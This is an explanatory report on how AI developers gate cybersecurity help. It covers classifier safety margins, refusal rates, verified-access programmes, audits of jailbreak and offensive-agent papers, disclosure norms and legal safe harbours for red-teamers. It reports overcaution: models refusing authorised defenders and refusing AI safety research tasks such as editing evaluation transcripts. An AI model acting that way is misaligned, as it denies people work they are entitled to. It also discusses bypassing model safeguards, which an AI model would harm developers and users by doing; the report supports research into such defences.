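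Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two small models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

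The results support partial help as a general policy, but they give little information about what security testers lose. The automated helpfulness scale gives three out of four points to an answer that offers concrete alternatives, which might be useless to an engineer who needed the omitted part. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach that keeps the model's existing refusal boundary and adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

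### Anthropic's categories and its safety margin

In July 2026, Anthropic described four categories of computer security work that Claude Fable 5's classifiers should distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, developing malware, getting past antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
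| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing existing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

*Penetration testing* and *red teaming* are simulated attacks that an organisation authorises to find its own weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work daily, and that a legitimate test differs from a harmful one only in who carries it out and whether they are authorised.

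Even the prohibited category includes some defensive work. SE Labs had to get altered malware past CylancePROTECT to check BlackBerry's repair, and that kind of test would be prohibited. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques but blocks them because they are much more useful to attackers. The categories cover conventional computer security and don't mention adversarial examples by name, so it is less clear how they would apply to the marketplace's image filter.

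Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. It calls this a *safety margin*. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

A wide margin can block many legitimate requests. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 security-related requests are attacks. With a narrow margin, the classifiers might catch 90 of the attacks and wrongly block 5% of the other 9,900 requests, or 495. With a wide margin, they might catch 99 attacks and wrongly block 20% of the others, or 1,980. The wide margin would then wrongly block 1,485 more requests to stop nine more attacks, or 165 for each additional attack stopped. That would be justified if each attack could shut down a hospital, but not if the attacks were minor nuisances.

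Anthropic uses a *fallback* to make each wrongful block less disruptive. When it restored Fable 5 after the June suspension, Anthropic explained that if a classifier blocked a request to the model, the system notified the user and sent the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Either model may answer a routine question well, but the fallback is much less useful to someone who needs to examine Fable 5 itself. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model at its launch because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

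The margin can shrink as the classifiers improve. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could then help many more people interpret laboratory results or study biology. It still passed professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for drug development.

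Anthropic's written rules depend more on permission than its classifiers do. Its *Usage Policy* allows security research on systems that the user owns or operates, on other systems with their owner's authorisation, and within authorised bug bounty programmes. It forbids users to circumvent the guardrails of other platforms, or to jailbreak Anthropic's own products without the company's prior authorisation. The policy would therefore allow the marketplace's engineer, but not the gun seller, to test the filter. A classifier can't check whether a user has permission, so it may block work that the policy allows. Under the policy, being blocked doesn't by itself mean that the user has broken the rules.

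### What refusals cost honest researchers

The best measurement of how often AI models refuse legitimate defenders comes from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations in which student defenders had asked AI models for help. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although every one came from an authorised defender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

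The models refused most often on some of the most useful tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means making a computer harder to break into, and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but they never refused to help analyse logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", which defenders need to describe what they are defending against, compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

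These figures are somewhat dated, because all three models came out in 2024. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals, so some students in the 12.2% may have received a little help. More recent complaints suggest the problem has persisted. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, wrote that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Two months later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

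AI models can also refuse to help with AI safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused such work. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Sometimes the models objected to the aim of the research, such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. In other cases they wrote that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training without human approval.

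The researchers had chosen topics that earlier versions handled unusually, so the results don't show how often refusals occur in normal use. But two refusals also interrupted the UK AI Security Institute's work. In one, Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't format text that described the study's test scenarios. This refusal probably kept nothing useful from attackers, since the request came from a government safety institute. In the other, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help edit transcripts so that models under evaluation would say they were in ordinary use, objecting that this would trick them. It complied after a researcher added a written explanation of the work, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 still refused.

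*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a more reassuring pattern in experiments related to the welfare of AI systems, which it rated by how much a refusal would harm safety research. In the two where refusal would do the most harm, Kimi refused less than 1% of the time and the other four models never did. When the user said one experiment wasn't for research, refusals rose from 15–17% to 51% for Claude and from 13–18% to 55% for Kimi. Models can therefore distinguish some useful research from pointless cruelty, although a dishonest user could claim a research purpose.

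### Whether refusals stop attackers

An attacker refused by one model can try another, so a refusal achieves little when other models are equally useful for the task. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that eight less capable models could produce the same exploit demonstration. A refusal achieves much more when the model can do something the others can't. Anthropic partly follows this reasoning in its rules. It aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and it treats easier flaws as low-risk. Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes sense for the same reason, because it gives an attacker little new if everyone can already use that model.

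A developer might let its assistant help with an attack because rival assistants would help anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe objected to similar reasoning from researchers who publish because others will. Their objection applies to developers too, but with less force, because even if the hosted services all agreed to refuse, people could still use open-weight models they have already downloaded.

Driving attackers away also makes them harder to study and stop. Guru and colleagues could study banned accounts because the people behind them had used a hosted model whose developer kept records. An attacker who moves to a private copy of an open-weight model leaves no such records and can't be banned. If the private model is much weaker, everyone else may still be better off.

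The other main objection is that someone could assemble an attack from several partial answers that each look harmless. Yuan and colleagues note that people sometimes disguise a harmful goal as coursework or security research and then press for operational detail. Their training method scores the prompt and the final answer, so each answer in a series could earn a good safety score even if the combined answers would not.

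How serious this is depends on what the pieces contain. Combining ten general explanations of adversarial examples doesn't produce a photograph that defeats the marketplace's filter, because they all lack the working detail. With program code, however, each part may be complete and look routine, and the finished program may still be an attack.

A developer can reduce this risk by judging the whole conversation and looking for patterns across a user's account, which requires keeping records. SC Media reports that Anthropic began keeping business customers' data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days as a safety measure, which may cause trouble for companies with strict confidentiality duties. These checks fail if a person gets different pieces of an attack from different companies, because no developer sees them all.

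### Verified access

A tester who wants more help can simply say they have permission, but so can anyone else. In the student competition, the models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. The difference may partly reflect which tasks students felt they had to justify, but Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may also have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreak attempts.

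That association could be accurate. The refusal rates imply that only about 6% of the students' prompts mentioned authorisation. If 30% of attackers' prompts did, mentioning it would multiply the odds that a request was an attack by five. Most people who mentioned it could still be honest. If 1% of all requests were attacks, about 5% of those mentioning authorisation would be. A model that refused every request mentioning authorisation would turn away roughly 20 honest users for every attacker.

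One response is to give the user's stated purpose less weight. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how harmful that attack could be, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users need it, and how technically complex it is. This would treat equivalent requests more consistently, but it can't distinguish the marketplace's engineer from the gun seller when both want the same photograph.

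Verified access replaces the claim with evidence that is harder to fake. Suppose half of honest testers can pass a check but only one attacker in 200 can. Passing would then reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of 100. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026:

- *Defense Access* covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Individuals need a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves.
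- *Red Team Access* covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each. They need evidence such as a testing accreditation or staff with recognised qualifications. The target for a decision is two weeks, but reviews have been taking longer.
- *Specialized Access* covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and allows up to 25 users per organisation.

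Besides checking identity, the program requires an organisation's own red team to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Because accounts can be stolen, Anthropic also requires organisations to use stronger login security and normally keeps participants' data to monitor for misuse. It bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and some other activities at every level. It also warns that its safeguards will still block some approved work.

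OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. OpenAI says the programme is based on identity and trust, and that the answers users get depend on their level of access. It says verified users still may not create malware, steal data or test systems without authorisation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the most permissive models may come with restrictions when customers keep no records or use another company's platform, because OpenAI then knows less about who is using the model and why.

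In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was giving vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a narrower public release in September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model initially helped only with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and that trusted Daybreak users would get more access later.

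Verified access for biology has developed more slowly. In August, Anthropic had only begun enrolling participants in a programme with the US government to let life scientists use its Mythos models. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with safeguards that allow more biological work. Confirming a biologist's employer doesn't establish what that biologist will do with a dangerous method, and some state weapons programmes have real laboratories and qualified staff. Credentials are therefore weaker evidence in the most dangerous biology than in routine security testing.

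Some honest people will also fail the checks or have no way to complete them. Anthropic's program doesn't let independent researchers apply for Red Team Access, even though individuals have found and reported serious jailbreaks. Someone trying to avoid a government's face recognition system can't ask its owner to authorise a test. A defender who has just discovered an intrusion can't wait two days for approval, so organisations that may need the help have to apply in advance.

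## What attack researchers do and what conferences and law require

AI companies control who gets their assistants' help with an attack, but researchers who build attacks mostly decide for themselves whom to warn and what to release. Two audits have examined what these researchers write about those decisions.

### Two audits of attack papers

Lent and colleagues drew their 80 papers on the security of language technology from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. Sixty were from 2019 to 2023 and 20 were from 2024. The team searched for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor" (a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model). For each paper, they looked for an ethics section, read the parts where authors usually discuss risks, and searched the full text for words such as "disclose" and "malicious".

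They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the papers. None reported coordinated disclosure, not even those that had tested OpenAI's models. No usable code was available for 36% of the papers, because the authors had published none, the link was broken or the online folder was empty. Several teams that proposed defences described them as unlikely or impossible to misuse, but another warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

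In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers on autonomous offensive agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a computer break-in. They found 35 of the papers through a database search and 19 by following citations to two early papers, one of which was their own. Happe scored each paper on eleven points, two AI models scored the papers separately, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

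| What the 54 papers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Protecting the test environment from the agent | 91% |
| Recognising that others could misuse the work | 57% |
| Releasing the code or the offensive prompts | 50% |
| Bypassing a language model's safeguards | 17% |
| Taking a concrete step against misuse | 15% |
| Withholding or restricting the code for security reasons | 7% |

Happe and Cito emphasise that papers recognising misuse outnumber those doing something about it by nearly four to one, but they set a lower bar for recognition than for action. They counted a passing mention of misuse as recognition, but did not count general advice to defenders as a concrete step. If they had counted only papers with a specific example of misuse as recognising it, the ratio would be 19 to eight, or about 2.4 to one. Happe and Cito themselves get about two to one when they count general advice as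 a step.

Both audits measure what papers report, so they could have missed teams that emailed a developer without mentioning it. Often there was nobody to notify. Many papers in the first audit attacked small models that the researchers had trained themselves. In the second, only one of the 54 teams found a new software vulnerability, and it told the vendor. Most of the others automated known attacks.

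The nine papers that describe bypassing a model's safeguards are therefore more telling, because none mentions reporting the bypass to the model's developer. Happe and Cito think researchers now treat such bypasses as a routine by-product of their work. The practice goes back to the two early papers, one of which was their own. But few developers have a specific route for such reports, so the omission isn't entirely the researchers' fault.

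In their audit, Lent and colleagues count missing code as a shortcoming, because attackers will find time to rebuild an attack but busy defenders may not. Happe and Cito instead count public code as a risk and deliberate withholding as a safeguard. They differ partly because code that fools an old text classifier is less dangerous than a tool that breaks into computers. Release was not simply a sign of carelessness, since 70% of the papers that released code or prompts recognised the risk of misuse, compared with 44% of the rest.

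Lent and colleagues' advice is more flexible than their scoring. They recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication, releasing code "when appropriate", and explaining any decision to withhold it. They acknowledge that contacting everyone is hard at scale, because language researchers often test many models at once and can't easily hold a personal conversation with every developer.

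### What security conferences require

Conferences can influence these choices because researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), ACM CCS, NDSS, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS. All six reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics. Four refer authors to the 2012 Menlo Report, whose principles for computer research include respect for persons and weighing benefits against harms.

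| Conference | Ethics statement | Steps to reduce harm | Telling the vendor about a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Always | Required, along with a list of remaining harms | Before submission, unless the authors justify a delay |
| S&P | Always, though it may read "None" | Required in some cases | By the deadline for replying to reviewers |
| ACM CCS | If the work raises concerns | If the work raises concerns | Follows USENIX guidance |
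| NDSS | In some cases | In some cases | In some cases |
| EuroS&P | No separate section | Authors must weigh benefits and harms | Not specified |
| AsiaCCS | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Authors must consider everyone their work could affect and explain separately why they did the research and why they decided to publish it. They can't justify a procedure by citing earlier papers that used it. Approval from a university ethics board isn't enough either, because such boards may not understand security research. The organisers add that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish finished work.

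The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has a research ethics committee that checks papers reviewers flag and can recommend rejecting them. For 2027, the symposium has added a requirement that authors who develop new tools, including "new modes of attack", should discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm.

The timing of disclosure matters because a paper can leak during review. In January 2026, ACM CCS (2026) announced that unauthorised parties had downloaded about 500 files from HotCRP, its submission system. According to HotCRP (2026), the attackers couldn't choose which submission to download or see who had written it, and the flaw has since been fixed. Still, if any of those files described an attack that the vendor didn't know about, the attackers may have learned of it before the vendor did. The USENIX rule protects against this better than the S&P rule, which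 lets authors wait until they reply to reviewers.

USENIX also lets authors delay publication. It normally publishes first-round papers soon after the final versions are due, which in 2026 was January 15, but authors could ask it to hold a paper until the conference opened on August 12. That delay of nearly seven months would be enough to repair most hosted models.

The same conferences press authors to share attack code. USENIX expects authors to provide code and data when they submit and, if the paper is accepted, to keep whatever they provided publicly available. They may withhold material to prevent attackers from using it "before defenses are deployed", but they must explain why. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* allows similar exceptions and suggests partial or redacted versions. USENIX's wording suits a flaw that a vendor can fix, but gives less guidance on an attack against open-weight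 models, where some copies may never get a defence.

### Whether the rules change behaviour

Conferences can easily check whether a paper has an ethics section. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, report that USENIX Security 2025 rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because they lacked the newly required section. The team also studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. Interviewees complained that rules differed between conferences and changed from year to year. Several warned that too many rules would encourage authors to have a language model write the section instead of thinking about the ethics of their work.

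Happe and Cito share that concern. They expect authors to satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms, without doing more to prevent them. Their audit can't test this, because most of the papers it covers came out before the 2026 rules. They recommend asking authors more specific questions, such as how defenders can protect themselves against the new tool and whether the team reported any bypass of a model's safeguards.

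Machine-learning conferences have generally asked less about attacks. NeurIPS required a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it the following year with a checklist that includes questions about harmful uses and safeguards for releasing risky data or models. ICML introduced a required impact statement in 2024 but supplied a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing to highlight. ICLR has encouraged an ethics statement without requiring one. These policies mostly concern data, models and effects on society, and give little guidance on when to tell a developer about an attack. The requirements for a jailbreak paper can therefore differ considerably depending on where it is submitted.

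### Whether to publish another attack at all

Tramèr and colleagues warned the designers of the thirteen defences they broke before publishing their attacks. They justified publication by arguing that it would help people designing new defences significantly more than it would help attackers.

One defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked combined an image classifier with a separate detector for each class, and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class flagged it as suspicious. The defence's designers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool many detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only one. When Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one detector at a time, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. They used only well-known techniques, so designers probably learned more from this than expert attackers did.

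In a 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts, the researcher Javier Rando argued that most new jailbreak papers teach much less than earlier ones did. He compared the field to the ImageNet competition, in which teams tried to get the highest score on a shared set of images. He wrote that many papers exploit a known weakness slightly more often. Researchers already know that role-play can defeat safeguards, so another fictional scenario adds little. As evidence, he pointed out that researchers still test defences with the original GCG attack rather than its marginally better successors.

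Rando thinks researchers should avoid making new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. For him, good reasons include breaking a defence whose designers claim it is robust, revealing a new kind of vulnerability, or examining a new kind of product, such as an AI agent. He would not accept a small change that gets an old attack past the latest patch, because researchers already know that such patches leave the weakness in place.

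His objection about scientific value also affects the argument about misuse, because if a paper teaches defenders almost nothing, even a small gain for attackers makes publishing it harmful on balance.

Some of Rando's colleagues replied that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but said that people should work on more promising problems where they can. Others pointed out that authors are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help judge it. Another reply was that AI systems are getting harder to attack. Rando accepted this but attributed most of the progress to closed commercial systems with many components, which are hard for outsiders to study.

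Training students is a better reason to do incremental work than to publish it. A student can learn by reproducing a known attack or by breaking a research defence, and Tramèr and colleagues included exercises for readers who wanted to try. Neither requires publishing a new jailbreak for a product in use. The case for publishing small improvements has also weakened since 2025, because AI agents such as those in *Claudini* can now make them.

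Rando's standard would be too strict for studies that repeat earlier work. Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce published success rates, and repeated tests are the only way to learn whether old attacks still work on new models. USENIX Security invites papers that verify or refute earlier results, so researchers can submit such studies without claiming to introduce a new attack.

Security conferences already apply part of Rando's standard. ACM CCS excludes papers that merely collect examples or report trial and error. It normally requires papers on attacking machine learning to explain how practical the attack is and how widely it applies, for instance across several families of models. USENIX asks for much the same. These are sensible tests of scientific importance, but they also favour the attacks that would be most useful to criminals. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak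 scores higher if it works on many targets and takes little effort to use. Conferences that reject minor jailbreaks will publish fewer attacks, but the ones they publish will need more careful disclosure.

Researchers can also study failures that have little to do with attack text. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that testers focus too much on flaws in individual models and should examine the whole system, including its data, its users and the people responsible for monitoring it. A researcher who finds that nobody reads a system's alarms, for example, could help its operator and publish the finding without giving readers a working jailbreak.

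### The legal risk to an honest tester

A researcher who follows every conference rule may still break a contract or a law. AI companies' terms of service often forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards. A company can close the account of a user who does this and may be able to sue for breach of contract. USENIX Security expects authors who violate such terms to have considered the risks and concluded that the violation was appropriate. It would like them to explain this in the paper but accepts that some will prefer to leave out the details. Researchers who considered the risks but left out the details for legal reasons can therefore look careless in an audit of what papers report.

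Criminal law is less clear. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. This ruling helps a researcher who types a jailbreak into an ordinary chatbot account, but it helps less if the company closes the account and the researcher opens another under a false name. The court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

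Since 2022, US Department of Justice guidelines have told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Lent and colleagues stress that this protection isn't written into the law, so some research may be illegal even though nobody will prosecute it. A later administration could withdraw the guidelines, and they don't prevent a company from suing. It is also unclear how far the guidelines cover AI research that isn't about security in the usual sense, such as testing whether a chatbot gives racist answers.

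Copyright law adds a further risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In 2024, researchers asked for another to cover studies of bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems. The Librarian refused after the US Copyright Office concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over accounts, not from Section 1201. That conclusion gives researchers some reassurance about copyright, but they still depend on the companies' permission.

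The law also varies by country. Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect security researchers who meet certain conditions, including promptly reporting what they find. Someone in Lisbon who tests a chatbot run from California may still have to consider American law.

### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for two kinds. Under the legal one, a developer would not sue over good-faith safety research that followed its disclosure rules, and under the technical one, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for that work.

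The technical promise is harder to keep, because a developer often can't tell a researcher's jailbreak from a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted outside organisations, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or set up an independent review of suspended accounts. Developers would no longer be the only ones deciding who may test their products. But researchers without an institution to vouch for them might still struggle to get access.

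*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, added proposals for standard flaw reports, rules of conduct for testers and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer. It also proposed that developers' disclosure programmes, several of which exclude jailbreaks, cover a wide range of AI flaws.

Adoption since then has been partial. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Anthropic has an open reporting channel for Fable 5, but its usage policy still forbids unauthorised jailbreaking. The company can therefore accept a report without having permitted the test that produced it, and a cautious university lawyer would want written permission for the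 test.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak while testing an open-weight model at home, and company A offers a safe harbour but company B doesn't. The researcher can safely check whether the jailbreak works on A's chatbot and report it. If they test B's chatbot, they could lose their account or be sued, so they may never try. B's users then stay exposed to a weakness that B could have fixed.

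The researcher could warn B without testing its chatbot, but B might ignore a report with no evidence that its product is affected. If they have already run the test, reporting the result identifies them to the company most able to sue them. If the report has a 2% chance of leading to a dispute that costs $100,000, sending it has an expected cost of $2,000, while staying silent costs nothing. Many developers also pay nothing for jailbreak reports.

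Someone who still wants the public to know could post the jailbreak anonymously. This avoids the lawsuit and any confidentiality agreement, but B would learn of the attack at the same time as everyone who wants to use it. Nobody has measured how often legal fears lead researchers to keep quiet or publish without warning. Few reporting systems accept anonymous reports, though doing so would make both less likely.
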